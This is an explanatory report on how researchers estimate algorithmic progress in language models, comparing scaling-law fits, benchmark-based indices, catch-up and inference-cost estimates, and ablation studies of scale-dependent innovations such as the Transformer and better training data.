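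The main doubt is whether gains in small models carry over to large ones. Leading models can have a thousand times as many parameters as the speedrun's. Jordan tested an October 2024 version of the speedrun code on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 for 2.5 times less money than Karpathy's earlier code. The speed-up on the small model was about 3.5-fold at that point, so most of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger, though the two tests used different scores. Muon has also been used to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

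Other improvements depend on the model size at which they were found. Karpathy tuned the amount of text per training step on a small model, but a larger one worked better with twice as much. Contestants who spend two years on one target will also find tricks that help only with that target. Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

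The measured gain can also depend on the test. Karpathy's 2024 reproductions of GPT-2 matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with perhaps a third to a tenth as much text. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, their newer dataset may resemble that test more closely than the old one, in which case the savings would be smaller on other tasks.

Retraining to a fixed score also doesn't measure the progress that first makes an ability possible. OpenAI notes that when a model first becomes able to do something, better algorithms may have cut the compute required from an impossible amount to a large one. That could be the most important advance, but the measurement starts only once the first model has reached the target. In the speedrun, a method that taught models to work through long mathematical problems would not count unless it also helped them predict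 web text.

Nobody can run this kind of contest with the largest models, because testing a single change at full scale may cost millions of dollars. Estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier therefore rely mostly on statistical comparisons between models that companies have already trained.

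## Estimating algorithmic progress from trends across models

Researchers can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute without retraining any models. They collect the dates, training resources and test scores of many published models and fit a formula to the data.

### A scaling law that includes the date

The common figure of threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

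L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible model would still have, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training text. A, B, α and β are constants.

This formula describes one set of methods. To let methods improve, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow with the calendar even when the real numbers stay the same:

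N_eff = N × e^(g × t) and D_eff = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates at which researchers get better at using parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. Effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g + h) each year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

Ho and colleagues took their data from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. They found more than 400 models, of which 231 had all the necessary information. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the losses are for three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one, the Penn Treebank, mostly from newspapers. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the losses of models left out of the fit. It omits E, which couldn't be estimated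 precisely from the data.

According to this fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). The central coefficients put g at about 0.06 and h at about 0.9, so nearly all the gain seems to come from better use of data. But neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of the data, one rate tended to rise as the other fell, and only their sum was reasonably stable.

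A simpler check gave similar results. The team looked for later models that matched the losses of three well-known models with less compute. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

The trend, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while training compute grew about a millionfold. No comparison within the dataset shows an algorithmic gain close to that size. Ho and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because nobody trained an enormous language model with 2014 methods.

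### Where the formula is weakest

Newer models tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and date on loss. If every developer had trained a model exactly ten times larger each year, the two effects would be impossible to separate. Real models vary more than that, but the correlation still makes the estimate imprecise. Pooling the ten best variants of the formula gives an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months for the halving time. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate of threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold.

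Using the date alone also means assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, whose estimate for GPT-2-level training was discussed earlier, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Taken literally, that would be a gain of about 12% a year.

The discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes (2026), includes an example of unequal methods. A commenter compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two publicly documented model families from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute, although its earlier date would suggest that it was less efficient. Byrnes suspects that Gopher's training data were better, since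 DeepMind could use far more books.

The formula can't separate better data from better use of the same data. It also applies the same yearly gain to small and large models, although *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a total gain of only about 7.9-fold at very small scale. It covers only *pretraining*, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much of their effort into *post-training*, which teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions or work through problems. Post-training can make a model far more useful without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia text.

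### From loss to a capability index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced loss with a general measure of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

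They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, the team needed models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Once k is known, subtracting the contribution of compute from any other model's capability gives its b, and the yearly rise in b can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute.

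With k at its average of 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope k, which enters the calculation twice. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20 attributes 0.32 of those units to compute and leaves 0.23 for algorithms, equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency. With the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 units and leaves 0.36. Each unit also takes more compute to match at this lower slope, so the efficiency gain is 20-fold. The published figures for these two families are 4-fold and 20-fold, and the intervals for all three families together run from 1- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA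 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

The estimate also depends on which models one tracks over time. Tracking the models with the highest b, rather than the most capable ones, gives a gain of about 9-fold a year. Both figures exclude models known to have been made by *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Including them, with a slightly lower k, gives about 5-fold a year.

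Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated algorithmic progress from METR's time horizon, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025 while compute also grew at a steady rate. They used a simple model in which the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and calculated that algorithms must have improved about 3.5-fold a year to fit both trends. This estimate depends on their disputed assumption that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute.

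### How fast followers catch up

*Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another model has already reached. The highest estimate is in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

He starts with a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Taking the models in order of release, he keeps each one that reaches the score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fits a straight line to the training compute of these models over time, on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives the rate of catch-up for that score without requiring a scaling law.

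Scher did this for scores at five-point intervals, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with more weight on scores where he trusted the data, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The compute needed would halve every three months at the median rate and every two months at the weighted average. Taking other evidence into account, he estimated about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

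The line for a score of 50 falls 2.1-fold a year, while the line for 45 falls about 30,000-fold. A reader objected that the results depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which makes any competent successor look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The reader accepted that the two models weren't driving the result, although that is still a large drop from removing only two models.

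The choice of reference model is still a concern, though a smaller one. About a week after Grok 3 became the first model on the trend line for a score of 45, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less estimated compute. The gap reflects differences in the two companies' methods rather than a week of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be an absurd 5¹², or about 240 million.

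Selecting the model with the least training compute at each step also favors underestimates. A model whose compute is estimated much too low sets the trend, while one whose compute is estimated much too high usually drops out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave progress of about 200-fold a year because of a few mistaken estimates. He corrected the ones he found.

### All stages of training together

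Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess for algorithmic progress across all stages of training together is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is an informal judgement, and he warns that he might give a different number on another day.

Post-training has the least evidence, since companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Anthropic has informally estimated progress in post-training at threefold a year, without giving reasons. Ho's review also cites an estimate that the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, but this was a one-time gain, not a yearly rate. Threefold yearly progress in both pretraining and post-training would multiply to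 ninefold, so Ho's overall figure of tenfold is consistent with the older estimate for pretraining, though he doesn't derive it this way.

Direct comparisons give some support for rapid progress, though at a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Ho's review converts the difference into a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. This estimate relies on one test, and a model can do well on a popular test partly because its developers aimed for it.

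A gain of 10-fold a year would compound to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two designs are too similar to plausibly explain that gain, so Ho thinks better data may account for most of it. He therefore prefers the term "software progress". Distillation shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT needed to learn from.

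### The falling cost of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied what it costs to use a model rather than to train one. They took archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and fitted this equation:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. For models that offered the best combination of price and score at the time, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

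Some earlier estimates were as high as 1,000-fold, partly because they used the price per token. Reasoning models may have a low price per token but use very many tokens. Gundlach and colleagues instead use the total price of all the tokens.

Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. To reduce this effect, the team looked separately at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so many sellers compete to offer them. After dividing out the roughly 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware, the team attributed the remaining yearly improvement of about 3-fold to algorithms. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a figure of 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

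This average also covers a wide range of rates. On the same test, with open and closed models together and no adjustment for hardware, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models got larger and produced longer reasoning. When the team held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

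### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | What fell | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for the same loss | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Training compute for the same index score | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | Training compute for the same index score | 9 | 3–40 |
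| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training compute for the same time horizon | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| MIRI | Training compute for a score already reached | 16–60, best guess 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Compute for all stages of training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at the same score, without hardware gains | 3 | 1.5–6.8 on GPQA Diamond |

The ranges aren't directly comparable because some are 95% intervals, those for Scher and for Ho's guess are 80% intervals, and the one for running costs is a 90% interval.

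Part of the spread comes from differences in how the estimates measure performance. Post-training hardly affects the loss on Wikipedia text, but it can raise benchmark scores a great deal, so estimates based on benchmarks should be higher even if they contain no errors. They may also be too high, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions and their developers have had more time to prepare for the tests.

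Unlike the leaders, followers know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how someone reached it, and can train on the outputs of the model they want to match. Scher counts this kind of training, called distillation, as real progress, which is reasonable if the question is how much compute a follower will need. But progress measured this way is a poor guide to how fast the leaders would improve, because they have no stronger model to learn from. The distinction is hard to draw in practice because companies rarely disclose distillation. Ho thinks that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, may have learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

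Missing compute figures distort the comparison. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of o1, its first reasoning model, so Scher left it out. It was probably the first model at Grok 3's level, and if it used less compute than the first model Scher included, adding it would make the trend line start lower and fall more slowly. Most of the available figures also omit post-training and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company that shifts compute from pretraining to those stages will seem to have become more efficient even if its total compute hasn't changed.

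Reductions in training compute can also come with higher running costs. Scher compared two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appeared about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher and took about 11 times less compute to train, but it used about 60 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, which is also about an 11-fold difference. His analysis treats the newer model as a large advance in efficiency, although someone paying for its answers would get better results at a much higher price.

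### Similar numbers for different things

Byrnes begins with three estimates that roughly agree. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of about 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, which implies a halving time of 6 months. The 3-fold annual figure from *The Price of Progress* implies seven and a half months. Byrnes argues that each estimate measures something else, so their agreement is not independent confirmation of a single fact.

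In his view, the first mostly reflects the growing benefit of a few old inventions. If the Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grows with scale, then models benefit more from it as they get larger each year, and this may appear in the fit as algorithmic progress even if nobody has invented anything new. One commenter replied that the data include later models of many sizes, so the fit could in principle reveal if new models were no better than old ones of the same size. That is true, but the commenter conceded that the correlation between compute and date makes the results very noisy.

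Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. That could be called a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but multiplying it by the full increase in chips would overstate the total gain, since utilisation only returned to where it started. Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei included. He has never trained a language model and says he remains confused by the claim.

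Byrnes accepts the third figure but attributes it mainly to distillation. As the best models improve, developers can distil them into better small models, which lowers the price of a given score. A commenter objected that distillation should give a single gain when developers first adopt it, after which small and large models would improve in step. Byrnes replies that the price of a *fixed* score will still fall even if they improve in step. With a better teacher, a 40-billion-parameter model might reach a score that previously took 100 billion parameters.

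Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size and data. To see whether such slow progress fits the 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2-level training, he suggests 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running them more efficiently and 8-fold from better data. The 5-fold gain from learning algorithms would be only 26% a year over seven years. He chose these rough guesses to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it.

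The objection affects the meaning of the 2024 estimate more than its size. Compute requirements may well have fallen threefold a year while the number of useful new ideas grew slowly, if data and scale accounted for the rest of the decline. Forecasts of what more researchers could achieve depend on how much of the decline came from new ideas.

### Choosing a figure

Catch-up progress is the right measure for how an existing ability spreads to companies with smaller budgets. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, matching it a year later would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Scher's best guess of 20-fold progress. His interval runs from 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a planner should consider the whole range. This estimate assumes that followers can learn from existing models. If the leaders kept their systems private, the lower rates of progress would be more plausible.

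The index-based figures are more suitable for estimating how much better algorithms add at the frontier. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate, as their central figure, that algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year even if training compute stopped growing, a little over half the recent rate of 0.55. But this assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same speed without more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume the opposite, and in their model halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

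The number of AI systems a company can run on its existing chips depends on running costs, so the 3-fold estimate from Gundlach and colleagues is the closest match. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this estimate as the ideal measure of efficiency and gives it half the weight in an average of four estimates. The estimate applies to systems of constant ability, but a company that always switches to the newest and best model may be able to run fewer copies each year.

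None of these figures separates the effect of new algorithms from that of better data. The retraining studies do this more reliably, but only for small models. Multiplying a yearly gain in algorithms by the growth of training compute also requires both numbers to cover the same stages of training. Combining the 10-fold guess for all stages with a compute trend that mostly leaves out post-training could count the same improvement twice.

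### Data that would narrow the range

Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would score 65 on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴. The prediction's date has passed, so researchers could soon test it by scoring newer models on the same version of the index and estimating their compute. One model would provide only weak evidence, because a critic of Scher's method predicted nearly the same figure, 3 × 10²³, and even a threefold yearly gain would fall inside Scher's 80% interval.

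The estimate of the slope k rests on twelve models from one company, so data from more model families would help. Developers often release a model in several sizes. If they published the training compute of each and said which ones they had distilled, researchers could see whether LLaMA 3.1 is an exception or whether added compute improves capability less with newer training recipes.

Training old recipes at new scales would be even more informative. Nobody knows how well GPT-2's methods would work with a thousand times the compute, because nobody has had a reason to pay for such a run. The statistical studies are all attempts to estimate the answer. Even a moderately large run would show whether the curves for old and new methods stay parallel. For running costs, Gundlach and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a benchmark score to also publish the cost of obtaining it.

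AI companies already have much of the missing information. They know how much compute they used for each stage of training, including experiments, generating synthetic data and training the larger models from which they distilled smaller ones. They also compare old and new methods at several scales before they commit to an expensive run. If they published even rough compute totals for models a year or two old, that would remove much of the guesswork about post-training.

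## Why better algorithms often need more computing to pay off

A gain measured on a small model may be larger or smaller on a big one. A *scale-dependent innovation* is a method whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Byrnes suspected that much of the threefold yearly gain comes from a few old inventions that help more as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by an MIT team led by Hans Gundlach, who also led *The Price of Progress*, tested this idea by training old and new designs side by side.

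The team wanted to know which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 trend estimate.

### Taking a modern model apart

In an *ablation*, researchers remove or replace one part of a model and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach's team started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the speedrun model. They swapped in one older part at a time and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, at which a model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

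| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they don't grow too large or shrink towards zero. An activation function determines how strongly each unit responds to its input.

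Multiplying such gains together exaggerates the total. When the team reversed four of the changes at once, the product of the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. For the whole step from a pre-Transformer model to the modern one, the prediction was 21.7-fold and the measurement 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the original Model T because the other parts don't fit it. (The measurements are themselves rough. Read from individual training runs instead of fitted curves, they come to 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold.)

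Three improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other studies: up to 2-fold for *mixture-of-experts* models (which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token), 1.68-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3-fold for better data. Even with these included, the total at small scale stays below 100-fold.

### Two curves with different slopes

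Before the Transformer, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer can compare each token directly with earlier ones. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a curve of this form to each design:

L − 1.9 = K / C^α

L is the loss, C the training compute and K a constant. The 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. On a chart with logarithmic scales, each curve becomes a straight line with steepness α. α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

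Because the lines have different slopes, the horizontal distance between them keeps growing. At a loss of 5.3 the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times less. In general, the gain grows in proportion to

C_new^(α_new / α_old − 1)

where C_new is the compute spent on the newer method. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With the slopes for the Transformer and the LSTM, the exponent is about 0.39. The table applies it to an invented method that starts out only twice as efficient as the old one.

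| Compute for the new method | Compute for the old method, same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 710,000 | 71 |
| 24,000 | 2.4 million | 100 |

Nobody improves the new method between the first row and the last. The developer just trains a larger model.

Most inventions help about as much at small scale as at large scale. The curves for the modern Transformer and an early-style one were nearly parallel, and so were those for two optimisers. Most of the speedrun's early gain also carried over to a much larger model.

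### The shares credited to two inventions

The other scale-dependent change the team examined was a correction to a formula. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make models larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. Kaplan's team erred partly because it used small models and left some of their parameters out of its count.

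The two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but the results diverge at larger sizes. Gundlach's team calculated the difference from the published formulas, without training any models. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then switched to the other recipe, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

The team then extended all these gains to the compute used for notable models in 2023. The paper's first version and its 2026 revision give different totals.

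| Gain over an LSTM | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer, very small scale | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer, at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| Early-style Transformer, at 2023 compute | 725 | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance, at 2023 compute | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total, at 2023 compute | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Share of the Transformer and Chinchilla | 89% | 88% |

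In the revision, the Transformer accounts for about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, Chinchilla's balance for 16% and everything else for 12%. The first version also gives a total of 21,400-fold by 2025, a figure that still circulates. This total covers two more years than the 22,000-fold estimate, so the two aren't comparable, even though they are close. The revision's figure for the same period as the estimate is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate.

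The data and token-splitting gains, which the team left out of the total as too uncertain, could explain some of that shortfall. Mixture-of-experts models could explain more. The paper counts them as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10²⁰, both growing with scale. Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the revised total to about 11,800. But some of the better recipes for these models appeared only after 2023, so they can't explain all of an earlier gain.

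### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by its size and the amount of text per parameter. The first version puts the 2023 level at 1.3 × 10²². The 352-fold figure therefore comes from extending two fitted lines across a 65,000-fold range of compute that the team never tested. A small error in either slope makes a large difference over that range. The revision included larger LSTMs than the first version, and its estimate for the Transformer was half the original.

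The LSTM result is less certain than the Transformer result. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have written very little about scaling LSTMs. The Transformer slope measured here also agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in a more careful study. The team tuned learning rates equally for both designs but acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap, and it didn't test later LSTM variants.

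Other studies provide some support. The 2024 trend study attributed a 60-fold gain to the Transformer, and another study estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 77-fold at 2017 compute is a little high but believable. In speech recognition, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had already found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs. Several other studies, however, found that changing the architecture or optimiser hardly altered the slope. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but how large it had become by 2023 is much less certain.

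### Why the rate depends on the reference model

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. In an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, using the same methods every year but more compute each time. Measured against an LSTM, efficiency grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

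Both measurements are correct. The first measures how much better off the developer is than in the LSTM era. But someone forecasting what new ideas will add next year shouldn't attribute that 63% to new ideas, since the example contains none.

Retraining to a fixed score avoids part of this problem, because the models being compared perform about equally well. But it has the opposite weakness, since a method that helps only in large models will seem nearly useless at the scale of GPT-2.

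### If compute stopped growing

Forethought uses the first version's figures to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. At frontier compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Gundlach himself spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.58-fold a year and a doubling time of about 18 months. The text of the first version also gives a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP. All of these rates are well below threefold a year. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, after the Transformer had arrived, Gundlach's experiments predict only a 2.85-fold gain, or about 30% a year. The speedrun's average rate would imply a 6.8-fold gain over the same four years, so the experiments probably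 miss some useful inventions.

The accounting for effective compute, in which algorithms seemed to supply 41% of the growth, looks different in this light. If efficiency would have grown only 1.6-fold a year without larger training runs, instead of threefold, about 17 of those 41 percentage points come from algorithms alone. The other 24 needed both an invention and the money and chips to use it at scale. (This applies a rate from 10¹⁸ FLOP to the frontier, where it may be different.)

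If algorithms become more valuable as compute grows, a halt in that growth would slow progress in two ways. Developers would lose the direct benefit of larger training runs, and existing algorithms would stop becoming more valuable. New algorithms might also be harder to recognise, since a method that will give a 100-fold gain at full scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the two possibilities with simple models of capability (C), algorithm quality (A) and training compute (T). The usual assumption is C = A × T. The extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them.

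Suppose T stays at 10. In the first model, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 1,000. In the second, capability stays at 100 until someone buys more compute, and raising T to 100 as well would bring it to 10,000. Automated researchers who developed much better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would therefore raise capability a lot in the first model but very little in the second.

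Cunningham and colleagues regard the case against the first model as conclusive, but they give too much weight to experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The problem also affects their own estimates. They can measure how capability responds to training compute, and they assume it responds equally to algorithmic efficiency, which may not hold if algorithms help more at large scale.

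All of this evidence concerns pretraining. Nobody has measured the same curves for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind recent reasoning models. Forethought expects this method to depend strongly on scale, because the training rewards a model's successes, and a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Small models do seem to level off at lower scores than large ones. A clean experiment would be difficult, since this training comes last and its results depend on every earlier stage.

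Limits on training runs would stay effective longer if better algorithms need more compute to pay off. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capped run could match a current 10²⁶ FLOP run in 4.2 years. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would take about 7 years, and if it doubled every 18 months, about 10. Forethought concludes that such a cap would need less support from controls on research. A plan that let training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms would be harder to carry out, because with enough compute even a badly built Transformer is obviously better than an LSTM.

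### Would researchers find other methods?

Past inventions may have favored large scale because researchers expected to have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which people know exactly which designs would produce superintelligence but can't afford the chips to run them. They suggest that we don't live in that world partly because nobody has an incentive to look for algorithms they can't use. On this view, the second model describes the choices researchers made while compute was growing, and they would look for methods that work with their existing chips if compute stopped growing.

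Forethought imagines a separate pool of inventions at each level of compute, which start to help only once training runs are large enough. Past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be weak evidence of how much remains to be found at 10²⁷ FLOP. The pool at the larger scale could be richer, so accepting that algorithms depend on scale might either raise or lower estimates of progress on fixed chips.

This is a reasonable objection to simple extrapolation, but it isn't evidence that the other methods exist. University researchers have always had small budgets and good reason to look for methods that work at small scale. The speedrun is a better test because contestants were searching for improvements at a fixed model size. They kept making progress after the obvious improvements were done, which gives the objection some support, but new inventions accounted for only a small part of the total gain.

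### How much of the progress is better data

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever progress compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks few recent inventions had a large effect and that better training data matter far more.

His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs much better than Meta's Llama 2 despite an almost identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts, but no benchmark tests that knowledge. Qwen3's dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

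Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply data prepared by human workers, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from AI laboratories as far as he could tell. The laboratories pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and buy replicas of popular websites in which models can practise. If he is right, laboratories buy some of what counts as algorithmic progress directly, by paying experts rather than chipmakers.

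He admits that his case rests on experience and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, reports almost exactly that experiment. It combined seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025), with seven public datasets from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

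At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and the newest model recipe a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the progress. Multiplied together, the two gains would be 44-fold, but changing both at once gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the MIT ablations, the separate gains imply a larger total than the combined gain. Even so, a statistical fit that simply added a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

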